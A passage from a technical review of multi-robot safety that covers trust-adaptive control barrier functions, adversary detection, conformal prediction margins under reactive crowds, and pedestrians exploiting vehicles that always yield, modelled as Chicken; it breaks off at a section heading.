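where $\hat F_j$ contains all the motions it predicts neighbour $j$ might make. Trust changes only $\alpha_{ij}$, the rate at which the margin may shrink. The worst case over the predicted motions stays in the constraint.

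The score has two parts, each between 0 and 1. To compute $\rho_d$, robot $i$ works out the most harmful motion by $j$ that it could still handle, and measures how far $j$'s motion is from that limit. The other part, $\rho_\theta$, compares $j$'s direction with the one robot $i$ expected, such as a straight line to $j$'s goal. A neighbour that leaves its route to make room scores higher than one that turns towards robot $i$. With a required minimum $\bar\rho$ for $\rho_d$, the trust score and the update rule are

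$$\rho = \begin{cases}(\rho_d - \bar\rho)\,\rho_\theta & \text{if } \rho_d \ge \bar\rho,\\ (\rho_d - \bar\rho)(1 - \rho_\theta) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \dot\alpha_{ij} = f_\alpha(\rho),$$

where $f_\alpha$ is an increasing function. For example, if $\bar\rho = 0.5$, a neighbour with $\rho_d = 0.9$ and $\rho_\theta = 0.8$ gets a trust of 0.32, and $\alpha_{ij}$ rises. One with $\rho_d = 0.2$ and $\rho_\theta = 0.3$ gets $-0.21$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ falls.

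The theory assumes perfect measurements of every agent's state and no limit on how hard a robot can accelerate or turn. It also assumes that each agent's velocity is a fixed, smooth function of the whole group's state. An agent that learns breaks this assumption, because it later responds to the same situation with a different velocity.

In the test, three robots had to reach their goals while an adversary chased one of them and two uncooperative agents drove across their paths. The robots didn't know which agent was the adversary and which were uncooperative, so they started with $\alpha = 0.8$ for every agent. When they used trust to adjust $\alpha$, they reached their goals close to their planned routes, but when $\alpha$ was fixed they veered away and never arrived.

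Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, add limits on the robots' controls and replace the smoothness assumption with a bound on how much an agent's velocity can change between two measurements. In a similar test, the adversary slowed down as it approached its target. The target's trust in it became positive and the constraint loosened for a while, although the adversary was still chasing it. The robots stayed safe, but the episode shows that the trust score measures how easy a neighbour is to avoid at the moment and gives little indication of what it will do next.

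### An agent that earns trust and then defects

The adversaries in these simulations give chase from the start. A cleverer one would behave well first. The two robots on a line are enough to work out what happens then. Let $h$ be the gap between A and B beyond the required separation, and suppose A has stood still for so long that B has raised $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 4. B may drive towards A at

$$v_B \le \alpha h - \hat v_A,$$

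where $\hat v_A$ is the highest speed that B thinks A might have.

Suppose first that B always uses A's true top speed, 2 metres per second. B has to stop approaching when $\alpha h = 2$, which leaves a margin of 4 metres with the old $\alpha$ and half a metre with the new one. If A then drives at B at full speed and B moves exactly at its limit, $h = (2/\alpha)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero, and B's reversing speed climbs towards 2 metres per second. Trusting A has reduced B's margin by 3.5 metres, but B is still safe.

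If B can reverse at only 1 metre per second, it reaches that limit when $\alpha h = 1$, and the gap then closes at 1 metre per second. The margin lasts 3.4 seconds with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.4 seconds with $\alpha = 4$, and the extra three seconds might be enough for B to reach a doorway.

The outcome is worse if B predicts A's speed from recent behaviour. Parwana and colleagues assumed in their simulation that a robot's velocity changes by at most 10% in each 0.05-second step. If A is standing still, this gives $\hat v_A = 0$. B can then reduce a half-metre margin to 39 centimetres within half a second if $\alpha = 0.5$, and to 5 centimetres if $\alpha = 4$. If A then sets off at 2 metres per second, it covers 10 centimetres before B's next measurement.

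| Speed B allows for in A | B's top reversing speed | After A defects, with $\alpha = 0.5$ | After A defects, with $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 m/s at any time | 2 m/s | Margin never runs out | Margin never runs out |
| Up to 2 m/s at any time | 1 m/s | Margin lasts 3.4 s | Margin lasts 0.4 s |
| Within 10% of the last measurement | 2 m/s | 0.28 m left at the next measurement | Too close before the next measurement |

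The later paper's bound on velocity changes helps because no real robot goes instantly from standing still to full speed. If A can accelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, its speed rises by at most 0.2 metres per second between measurements, so B can add that amount to A's last measured speed. B is then safe if the bound is correct and B can back away as quickly as A speeds up.

A changing $\alpha$ doesn't by itself damage the safety proof. If the constraint holds throughout, then

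$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\int_0^t \alpha(s)\,ds},$$

which is positive for any finite $\alpha(s)$. (If B updates its controls every $\Delta t$ seconds, $\alpha$ must also stay below $1/\Delta t$, or B could use up the whole margin in one step.) At the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$, the constraint becomes $v_B \le -\hat v_A$ and $\alpha$ disappears from it. So whether B can hold the edge depends on its reversing speed and on $\hat v_A$, and trust has no influence on either.

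The worst-case guarantee for the set $h \ge 0$ therefore remains after a defection, provided that set was robustly controlled-invariant to begin with and $\hat v_A$ covers everything A can do. A low $\alpha$ gives a slow robot more time but no guarantee, so the robot needs a better barrier. In the corridor, engineers could use $h = m - L$, and then trust could safely change how quickly the robot uses up that margin.

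B can't rely on lowering $\alpha$ once the attack has begun, because a lower $\alpha$ immediately requires a sharper retreat, perhaps sharper than B can manage. Parwana and colleagues therefore limit how fast $\alpha$ may fall, so that the program still has a solution. They note that a robot surrounded by adversaries would have to keep raising $\alpha$ until a collision became unavoidable.

Reinforcement learning can replace the hand-written trust rule. In *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems*, Berducci, Yang and colleagues (2023) train a network that reads the robot's recent observations and chooses $\gamma$, the fraction of the barrier's value that the robot may use up at each step. A fixed value is unsatisfactory because, in their simulations, the same controller reached its goal or failed depending on $\gamma$, the number of other robots, and how much distance those robots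 kept. They prove that a varying $\gamma$ preserves safety if the filter always has a solution. A robot knows too little about the others to ensure that, so they settle for keeping the probability of a violation below a chosen level. This statistical guarantee depends on the mix of agents in training, which may not include a defector that behaves like a cooperative agent until the last moment.

### Detecting an adversary in time

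Another approach assumes the worst only of agents that a detector has flagged. In *Adversary Detection and Resilient Control for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mustafa and Panagou base the detector on two quantities. The critical time $T_s$ is a cautious estimate of how long a robot has before it reaches the edge of its safe set, even if it takes its best evasive action. The critical zone $\eta$ is the largest change in relative position that could occur over the next $nT_s$ seconds if the robot evades as well as it can and the neighbour takes the worst possible action. The designer chooses $n$, which must be greater than 1.

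A robot flags its neighbour if two things stay true for $(n-1)T_s$ seconds:

1. The distance between them is smaller than the required separation plus $\eta$.
2. The neighbour is making no progress towards its own goal, or is moving away from it.

After that, the robot's constraint uses the most harmful action available to the flagged neighbour and the observed action of every other neighbour.

Their test is close to the defection scenario. One of three robots behaved normally for 800 seconds and then began to chase another. The detector flagged it at 907 seconds. Without a response, the chaser broke the safety distance at 1,116 seconds, 209 seconds after the warning. With the worst-case constraint switched on, the other robot escaped and reached its goal. But the chase was slow, the chaser had the same physical limits as its target, and it started far enough away to leave time for detection.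 A defector that had first earned enough trust to get within half a metre would leave much less time.

The second condition also creates a loophole. An attacker whose goal lies beyond its target can drive straight at the target without being flagged, because it is making progress towards its goal the whole way. Without the condition, though, the detector would flag many harmless robots that pass close by. The detector must also know each neighbour's goal, which is a reasonable assumption within a team but not among strangers.

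Mustafa and Panagou use a separate test for agents that mislead a formation without hitting anyone. A robot counts as adversarial if it is at the wrong distance from more than half of its neighbours. The test assumes that at most half of those neighbours are adversarial. In a simulation with six robots, two began to pull the group off course after 400 seconds. The other four reached the goal once the controller ignored those two.

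### Inferring what a neighbour is avoiding

A swerving neighbour may be neither hostile nor careless. It may have seen an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues use this to let robots learn each other's safety constraints without exchanging messages about them. The observer needs to know the action the neighbour's planner proposed and the one its filter allowed. The difference between the two points directly away from the obstacle. The distance follows from the fact that an active filter uses up exactly its permitted share of the margin:

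$$h(s_{t+1}, \theta) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t, \theta), \qquad h(s,\theta) = \|s - \theta\|^2 - r^2.$$

Here $s_t$ is the neighbour's position, $\theta$ the unknown centre of the obstacle, and $r$ the safety radius. Along the known direction, this is a quadratic equation with one positive solution.

Suppose a robot at 2 metres on a line tries to move to 2.5 but stops at 2.28. If $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, only an obstacle centred at 5 metres explains this. The method works only if the obstacle is affecting the neighbour's motion and the robot can move in every direction that matters. When a second constraint is active, such as staying close to a teammate, the equation no longer has a unique solution, so the observer uses a numerical search that starts from the simple solution.

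The robots take turns acting on everything they know. At each step, one robot does so while its teammates act only on what the whole team knows. That robot keeps an extra distance from obstacles, equal to the largest gap the formation allows. If the formation holds, its teammates avoid the obstacle even before they have inferred where it is.

In 100 random simulated runs with two robots, the method found 90% of the obstacles and inferred no false ones, with an average of 0.1 collisions per run. A method that searched for the obstacle that best reproduced the observed action found 80%, but also inferred 7.4 nonexistent obstacles per run. When the robots used a plain distance constraint instead of the barrier, the first method found 19% and collisions rose to 5.6 per run. The distance constraint takes effect only at the edge of the obstacle, so by the time one robot reacted, its teammate had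 often already hit something. Two four-legged robots joined by a rope also used the method to get round an obstacle and through a gap between two walls.

All of this depends on every robot running the agreed algorithm with the agreed constants. Suppose the robot in the example adopts a more cautious $\gamma$ of 0.1. It stops at 2.14 metres, and a teammate that still assumes 0.2 places the obstacle at 3.85 metres instead of 5. A trust-based filter changes this kind of constant, so engineers can't simply combine the two methods. A robot that had learned how its teammates infer obstacles could also brake when there is no obstacle and make them avoid empty space.

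## Do margins based on predictions survive when others react to them?

A worst-case filter keeps a distance based on how fast other agents could move, and in a crowd that distance may leave no path. Many planners therefore predict where people will go and add a margin for prediction errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical way to choose this margin from recorded errors. It needs no model of the people and works with any predictor, but it assumes that people will keep behaving as they did in the recorded data.

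### From recorded errors to a margin

The earlier example of a statistical guarantee used the 95th smallest of 99 recorded errors as a margin, which the next error would exceed at most 5% of the time. Each error, or score, is the largest distance at any moment of one encounter between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. The rule in Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, is to sort the $K$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank

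$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where $\delta$ is the failure probability and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $p = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95$.

The proof is a counting argument. If the next encounter arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, which keeps it within the margin. The guarantee holds however good or bad the predictor is, though a poor one makes the margin larger. A 5% failure rate requires at least 19 recorded encounters, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores.

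The planner adds the margin to the required separation. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 metres and the robot must stay 0.8 metres from people, it plans to stay 1.2 metres from their predicted positions. As long as a pedestrian is within 0.4 metres of the prediction, the real distance is at least 0.8 metres.

The 95% is an average over possible batches of recordings as well as over future encounters. A robot uses the margin from one batch, whose coverage typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points. Engineers who want 95% confidence that their own batch covers at least 95% of future encounters can use the rule in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026), which here means taking the 98th smallest of the 99 errors.

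### Why a new controller breaks the guarantee

The counting argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Knowing which encounter came last must therefore give no information about the size of its error. Scores from independent encounters with the same population and the same controller are exchangeable.

When a robot's safety margin changes how pedestrians behave, new prediction errors are no longer exchangeable with earlier ones. Pedestrians who used to wait for a robot with no margin may cross in front of one with a 0.4-metre margin, which the predictor doesn't forecast. The next error may then be more likely to rank among the largest.

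For example, suppose that the 95th percentile of the prediction errors is $0.4 + 0.5q$ metres when the robot uses a margin of $q$ metres. With no margin, the percentile is 0.4 metres. Once the engineers install a margin of 0.4 metres, the percentile rises to 0.6 metres, so the margin fails in more than 5% of encounters.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration with each new controller:

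1. Deploy the robot with the current margin, which is zero in the first round.
2. Record a new batch of encounters.
3. Compute a new conformal margin from the errors in that batch.
4. Move the margin most of the way to the new value, and repeat until it barely changes.

If the robot moves all the way to the new value each time, the model becomes

$$q_{\text{next}} = 0.4 + 0.5q.$$

The margin goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and settles at 0.8, where it equals the prediction error that results from using it ($0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.8$). With a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the margin goes to 0.4, 0.88, 1.46 and 2.15. Each increase in the margin raises the prediction error by more than the increase itself, so the margin keeps growing until the robot can't find a path.

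The general condition for convergence uses two sensitivity constants. $L_{\text{MPC}}$ limits how much the distribution of everybody's trajectories changes when the margin changes by one unit. (MPC is model predictive control, in which a planner optimises the next few seconds of motion and replans at every step.) $L_{\text{CP}}$ limits how much the conformal margin changes when the distribution changes by one unit. Binny and Dixit measure changes in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest average distance that trajectories must move to turn one distribution into the other.

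Let $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$ be the distribution that results from one round of calibrating on $\mathcal{D}$ and deploying the new margin. For two distributions with margins $q_1$ and $q_2$,

$$W\big(\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D}_1), \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D}_2)\big) \le L_{\text{MPC}}\,|q_1 - q_2| \le L_{\text{MPC}}\,L_{\text{CP}}\,W(\mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2).$$

If the product $L_{\text{MPC}}L_{\text{CP}}$ is below 1, each round multiplies the distance between $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$ by at most that product. When $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$ come from consecutive rounds, this means the changes shrink geometrically, so the process converges. It has only one fixed point, because a round would have to bring two different fixed points closer together, but by definition it leaves both unchanged.

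Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{\text{CP}}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That is reasonable when every error changes a little, but a high percentile can jump when a few errors change a lot. Suppose the error is 0.4 metres in 96% of encounters and 1.4 metres in the other 4%, so the 95th percentile is 0.4 metres. If another 2% of encounters switch to the larger error, the average error rises by only 2 centimetres, but the 95th percentile jumps to 1.4 metres. The planner's chosen path can also change abruptly, for example from passing in front of a pedestrian to passing behind, and then there may be no finite $L_{\text{MPC}}$.

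Moving only part of the way in step 4 helps when the margin oscillates. If the slope is $-1.2$, the margin swings more widely each round. Moving halfway changes the effective slope to $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, and the margin settles quickly. If the slope is $+1.2$, moving halfway gives $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$, so the margin still diverges.

### Simulations with two and three robots

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles crossing a circle. In the two-robot test, one robot used a margin and the other avoided collisions without one. In the three-robot test, all three used margins. Each method with margins used 1,000 calibration trajectories, either all at once or 250 in each of four rounds. A robot succeeded if it reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

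| Robots | Method | Predictions off by more than the margin | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.3% (15% allowed) | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated each round | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 40.4% (10% allowed) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
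| 3 | Recalibrated each round | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

A margin calibrated only once was much too large with two robots, which sometimes deadlocked, and far too small with three. Collisions were still rare with three robots, probably because they replanned constantly and all tried to avoid each other.

The headline improvement in success rate of up to 9.6% matches the relative rise from 88.5% to 97.0% with three robots, which is 8.5 percentage points. The version that achieved this also retrained the predictor. With three robots, recalibration alone did slightly worse than a single calibration. Its margins also started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran it past the stopping point, so a small change between two rounds doesn't prove that the process has converged.

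### Stronger reactions need more data

A reacting crowd also amplifies statistical errors. If engineers misjudge the 0.4 in the model by 1 centimetre, the margin settles 2 centimetres from the right value with a slope of 0.5, and 10 centimetres from it with a slope of 0.9. Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of encounters, so matching the accuracy of estimates in a crowd that doesn't react takes 4 times as many encounters with a slope of 0.5 and 100 times as many with a slope of 0.9.

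In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove a general version. Their constant $L$ limits how much the data distribution changes when the deployed predictor changes, and the amount of data needed grows as $1/(1-L)^2$. $L$ is not the product $L_{\text{MPC}}L_{\text{CP}}$, because they measure changes in distribution differently from Binny and Dixit. If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful predictions in every such environment, however much data it has. They prove this by constructing two environments that look almost the same under every predictor an engineer might try but settle at opposite extremes.

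Some environments with a large $L$ may still settle, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee for all of them. When $L$ is too large, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend weakening the feedback instead of collecting more data. For a robot, this could mean using a planner whose route changes less when the margin changes.

### Allowing for the reaction in advance

Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies once the margin has settled. In the model, every margin on the way from 0 to 0.8 was too small for the behaviour it caused. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* therefore aims for a guarantee in every round, which it calls an episode. It begins with a margin large enough to be safe, and before each change of controller it adds an allowance for how people might react. The next margin $r_{j+1}$ must satisfy

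$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|,$$

where $r_j$ is the current margin, $q_j$ is the conformal margin computed from the latest data, and $\kappa$ limits how much a prediction error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. If $q_j$ is smaller than $r_j$, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1 + \kappa}.$$

The allowance matters most when people become more predictable as the robot keeps further away. Suppose the 95th percentile of the errors is $1.2 - 0.5r$ metres when the margin is $r$ metres. With a margin of 2 metres, the engineers measure a percentile of 0.2. If they cut the margin to 0.2, the robot drives close to people, and the percentile rises to 1.1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the formula gives a margin of 0.8 instead, which equals the percentile at that margin. If the engineers underestimate $\kappa$ as 0.25, they get a margin of 0.56, which is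 too small because the percentile there is 0.92.

Something similar happened in the paper's simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes near. The predictor did not account for this reaction. When the researchers recalibrated without an allowance, the share of pedestrian paths that stayed within the margin fell almost to zero in the early episodes. With the allowance, the share stayed at its 90% target while the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres.

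In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others, and its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five episodes. Every method compared avoided collisions, even those without the allowance. The researchers explain that the other five had trained together to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour.

In the car simulation, the theorem gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of encounters in the next episode will be safe, provided the planner finds a path. This holds whether or not the margins settle. The paper proves that they settle when $\kappa < 1/3$, though the quadcopter's margin also settled with $\kappa = 0.6$. The confidence applies to one episode at a time. Over 20 episodes, the 5% chances of a bad calibration could add up to 100%, so a guarantee covering all 20 would require a much smaller chance in each.

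The weak point is $\kappa$, because nobody has proven a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to a car. If engineers estimate it from data, the guarantee depends on the estimate. The problem is easier when the engineers wrote the controllers for the whole team. Cherenson and Panagou use the same kind of allowance for six simulated drones carrying a load, with margins that cover errors in the force each drone applies. They calculate from the controllers and the limits on the force errors that changing the margins by 1 newton can raise the largest error by at most 0.106 newtons for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. All the changes they observed in simulation were within these bounds.

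They also count each mission as one data point, because drones on the same mission affect each other's errors. 500 missions with six drones therefore give 500 data points for each type of drone.

An allowance can also cover changes that the robot didn't cause. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address changes in conditions the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial calibration data for the observed conditions, and an extra margin covers the difference between that data and reality. The guarantee holds as long as that difference stays within a chosen limit. People's reactions to the robot count towards the same limit, but the method doesn't work out how large they will be.

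### Adjusting the margin while the robot runs

Online methods tighten the safety constraint after a bad prediction and loosen it after a good one, without waiting for a new batch of recordings. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) shows that this kind of adjustment achieves the intended failure rate over long periods without any assumption about how the data are generated. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies the idea directly to a robot's decisions.

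Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, combine it with a control barrier function $h$. The robot computes the barrier condition from its neighbours' predicted motion and adds an adjustable term $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\dot h} + \alpha(\hat h) + \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the hats mark predicted values. A lower $\lambda$ makes the constraint stricter. At the end of each period $k$, the robot's sensors show how the neighbours really moved. The robot then computes a loss $l_k$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, which is positive if the constraint it used was looser than the correct one, and updates

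$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta(\varepsilon - l_k).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the target loss and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up the updates over $K$ periods gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} l_k = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{K+1}}{\eta K}.$$

If the prediction errors are bounded, some value $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is strict enough to keep the loss at or below the target $\varepsilon$. Once $\lambda$ reaches or passes this value, it stops falling, so it never drops below $\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \eta$. The average loss over $K$ periods therefore exceeds $\varepsilon$ by at most $(\lambda_1 - \lambda_{\text{safe}} + \eta)/(\eta K)$. For example, if $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda_1 - \lambda_{\text{safe}} = 4$, the excess is at most 0.05 after 100 periods. After 10 periods the bound on the excess is 0.5, which allows almost any loss.

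This bound holds for every sequence of behaviour, including one that an opponent chooses to harm the robot. But it limits only the average loss. A loss of 0.4 in one period followed by $-0.1$ in each of the next four averages zero, and the robot may have hit someone in the first period. Huriot and Sibai state that their method doesn't guarantee collision avoidance. The proof also assumes that the filter always finds an acceptable action. An agent that behaves predictably for a long time makes $\lambda$ rise, which loosens the constraint just as a high trust score would.

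They tested the method by adding a simulated robot to recordings of pedestrians. In one scene, the robot was in collision during 14 video frames without the adjustment and during none with a target of $-0.2$ or $-0.4$, though it took 38% longer to reach its goal. With a target of 0.4, it was in collision during 18 frames. The recorded pedestrians couldn't react to the robot, so these tests cover bad predictions but not endogenous distribution shift.

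| Method | What it guarantees | When the guarantee holds | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calibration | A stated share of errors within the margin | In the next encounter | They don't react to the new controller |
| Binny and Dixit | The same | Once the margin has settled | Their reactions are gradual, weak enough and don't change over time |
| *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* | A stated share of safe encounters, with a stated confidence | In each episode | Their reactions have a known limit and don't change over time |
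| Huriot and Sibai | A limit on the average loss | Over many periods | Prediction errors have some upper limit |

### Behaviour that calibration misses

Both recalibration methods assume that people respond to a given controller in the same way in every round, which isn't true of people who are still learning. Suppose that in the model $q_{\text{next}} = 0.4 + 0.5q$, the 0.4 grows by 5 centimetres every round because drivers keep finding new ways to get past the robot. The engineers recalibrate each time, but their margin reflects the previous round, so it ends up 10 centimetres too small every time. They could add an allowance for learning if they knew how much drivers can learn between calibrations. The published proofs include no such term, and a limit on learning is harder to justify than a limit on acceleration.

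Sudden changes are worse, because the required margin can jump when only a few people change their strategy. If a trick spreads among drivers after the first 50 encounters of a 1,000-encounter round, the robot uses an outdated margin for the other 950. An online method would adjust the margin after one period, but only after the robot had made the mistake.

No analysis of the data can protect against an agent that deliberately behaves differently during calibration. If an attacker acts like an ordinary pedestrian in every recorded encounter, the data are the same as a harmless person's, and every method computes the same margin for both. A guardrail calibrated on test conversations has the same weakness. People can also cause this problem unintentionally, for instance if volunteers in a trial walk more carefully than they would on their way to work.

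Both recalibration methods collect data from the deployed controller, so engineers can record encounters during normal service, which avoids the problem with volunteers. An attacker can still wait until the margin has shrunk before acting. Engineers could stop such an attack by running a worst-case filter beneath the planner, as long as the attacker stays within the assumed physical limits. But that filter would also override the planner around harmless people whenever the smaller margin brought the robot closer than the worst case allows.

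## Can others exploit an agent they know will give way?

A worst-case filter can protect a robot from an attacker who waits for its safety margin to shrink, but it can't stop other agents from taking advantage of the way the robot avoids them. In one of Wu and colleagues' hardware tests, a robot had to keep a human from reaching a line. One controller had no safety violations in ten rounds but never stopped the human.

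### The freezing robot problem

The freezing robot problem in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) includes both standing still and making unnecessary manoeuvres when the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe.

One cause is growing uncertainty about where people will be. Suppose two people stand 3 metres apart and a robot needs a 1-metre gap to pass between them. If the planner expands the region where each person might be by half a metre per second in every direction, the predicted gap is too narrow after two seconds. A robot that needs three seconds to reach the gap finds no path, even if neither person moves.

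Better predictions only partly solve this. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that a robot can freeze even with an exact forecast of everyone's path, if its planner has no model of cooperation. For example, four people walking abreast may fill a corridor, so a correct forecast of their paths shows no gap. They would normally move aside for someone coming the other way, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this.

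Freezing also has milder forms, and a car creeping across a junction is a typical case. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) compares one experiment in which robots came to a complete stop only at 0.55 people per square metre with another in which performance had already fallen by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55. Vehicles can stall even when nobody is exploiting them, because each expects the other to take a gap, as happened in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026).

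A robot that counts on people to make room will move again, but people can learn that they don't have to move aside. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses the term "freezing robot problem" for what happens when pedestrians discover that a vehicle always yields and step in front of it every time. The vehicle correctly predicts that the pedestrian will push in, and it stops because of that prediction.

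### Why the careful player loses at Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each must swerve or drive on. Each would like the other to swerve, but both do worst if neither does. A driver who is certain the other will swerve should drive on, and one who is certain the other will drive on should swerve. So it helps to convince the other driver that you won't swerve.

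Other road users can expect a car with a safety filter to give way. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Adam Millard-Ball, who modelled crossings as games of Chicken at UC Santa Cruz, explains that pedestrians can therefore step out in front of an automated car with impunity, as long as it has enough distance to brake. They hesitate in front of human drivers, who may be drunk or distracted.

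Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, quantify this for a cyclist at a zebra crossing. They chose payoffs under which an automated car does better by stopping whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist always rides across. Against a human driver in a car at medium speed, the game has an equilibrium in which the cyclist yields about 94% of the time and the driver stops about 97% of the time. Both go and collide in about 0.17% of encounters. As automated cars replace human drivers in this model, collisions fall and the automated cars always wait.

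The exact percentages depend on the payoffs, which Michieli and Badia set by hand. They also show that a different rule can reverse the result. If cyclists lose priority at the crossing and always pay a fine for taking it, yielding becomes their best choice even when the car would have stopped. The car then drives on safely, provided that cyclists expect to be caught if they don't yield.

### Sequential Chicken

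Real road users have several chances to slow down before they meet, so *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) turns Chicken into a series of games. In Sequential Chicken, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point along two rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. If one slows down and the other doesn't, the faster one passes first. If they stay level all the way, they crash. The model measures every loss in seconds, so the loss from a crash is the time a person would give up to avoid one.

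In a simplified version that shows how the equilibrium works, every turn brings the players one step closer, whichever speed they choose. A player loses $T$ seconds by slowing down and $C$ by crashing. When the players are level with $n$ turns left, each has an expected loss of $w_n$, so $w_0 = C$, and each slows down on that turn with probability $q_n$.

A player who keeps going loses $w_{n-1}$ if the other also keeps going, and nothing otherwise. A player who slows down loses $T$, plus $w_{n-1}$ if the other slows down too, because they are still level. In equilibrium both choices must cost the same:

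$$(1-q_n)\,w_{n-1} = T + q_n\,w_{n-1}.$$

Solving this gives

$$q_n = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{T}{2w_{n-1}}, \qquad w_n = \frac{w_{n-1}+T}{2}.$$

If a player loses 1 second by slowing down and 100 by crashing, each player has an 8% chance of slowing down with ten turns left, 22% with eight left, 43% with five left and 49.5% on the last turn. The chance never reaches 100%, so neither player can be sure that the other will slow down. When they start ten turns away, they crash in about 0.4% of encounters.

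Accepting this risk reduces the time the vehicle loses to slowing down to about 0.68 seconds per encounter, compared with 1 second if it always yielded. But crashes add 0.42 seconds to its expected loss, for a total of 1.10, so by its own measure it would have done slightly better to yield every time. A higher penalty for crashes makes them rarer, but always yielding is still better. If a crash counts as a million seconds lost and the players start far enough apart, they crash in fewer than one in two million encounters, but the expected loss is still above 1 second.

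This calculation covers a single encounter. In a steady stream of pedestrians, a car that always yields may never get through, so the argument for a threat is stronger there.

### Pedestrians against a real vehicle

Soni and Fox tested Sequential Chicken with 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings in front of a vehicle large enough to carry one passenger. The vehicle chose its speed using the model, which treated a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay. For safety, the firmware capped the vehicle's speed at 0.2 metres per second. The pedestrians had to put one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed.

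The researchers recorded 572 conflict states, moments at which the pedestrian and the vehicle would have reached the crossing point together if neither slowed down. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of them. The passenger running the experiment moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. This produced more conflicts but also pushed the share of wins towards one half, so we can infer little from the 57% about how often people would push in on a road.

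Between 4 metres and 1 metre, pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, roughly as the model predicts. Below 1 metre, nearly all of them yielded, whereas the model predicts about half. In the best fit, a crash was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic, and suggest that people weren't afraid of such a slow vehicle with an operator ready to stop it. The model also counts a near miss as a crash, so the 3 seconds may partly reflect discomfort at the vehicle coming too close.

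Earlier experiments suggest that how strongly people avoid a collision depends heavily on the setting. According to the review *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory also behaved as if a collision were about as bad as losing 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, participants behaved as if a collision were almost infinitely bad. An engineer who used the laboratory figure to set a car's behaviour would badly misjudge how pedestrians respond to real danger.

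The best evidence of exploitation comes from three emergency stops. The vehicle's software ignored pedestrians when planning its path, so a passenger had to hold down a switch and release it to stop the vehicle if somebody was at risk. The participants involved in the three stops said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger, and would have been less aggressive if nobody had been there to stop the vehicle.

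Soni and Fox did not measure whether people became bolder over their 20 crossings, and moving the vehicle after each win would have partly hidden any such change. They also had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so the experiment can't show how much the threat improved the vehicle's progress.

### Credible threats or safe punishment

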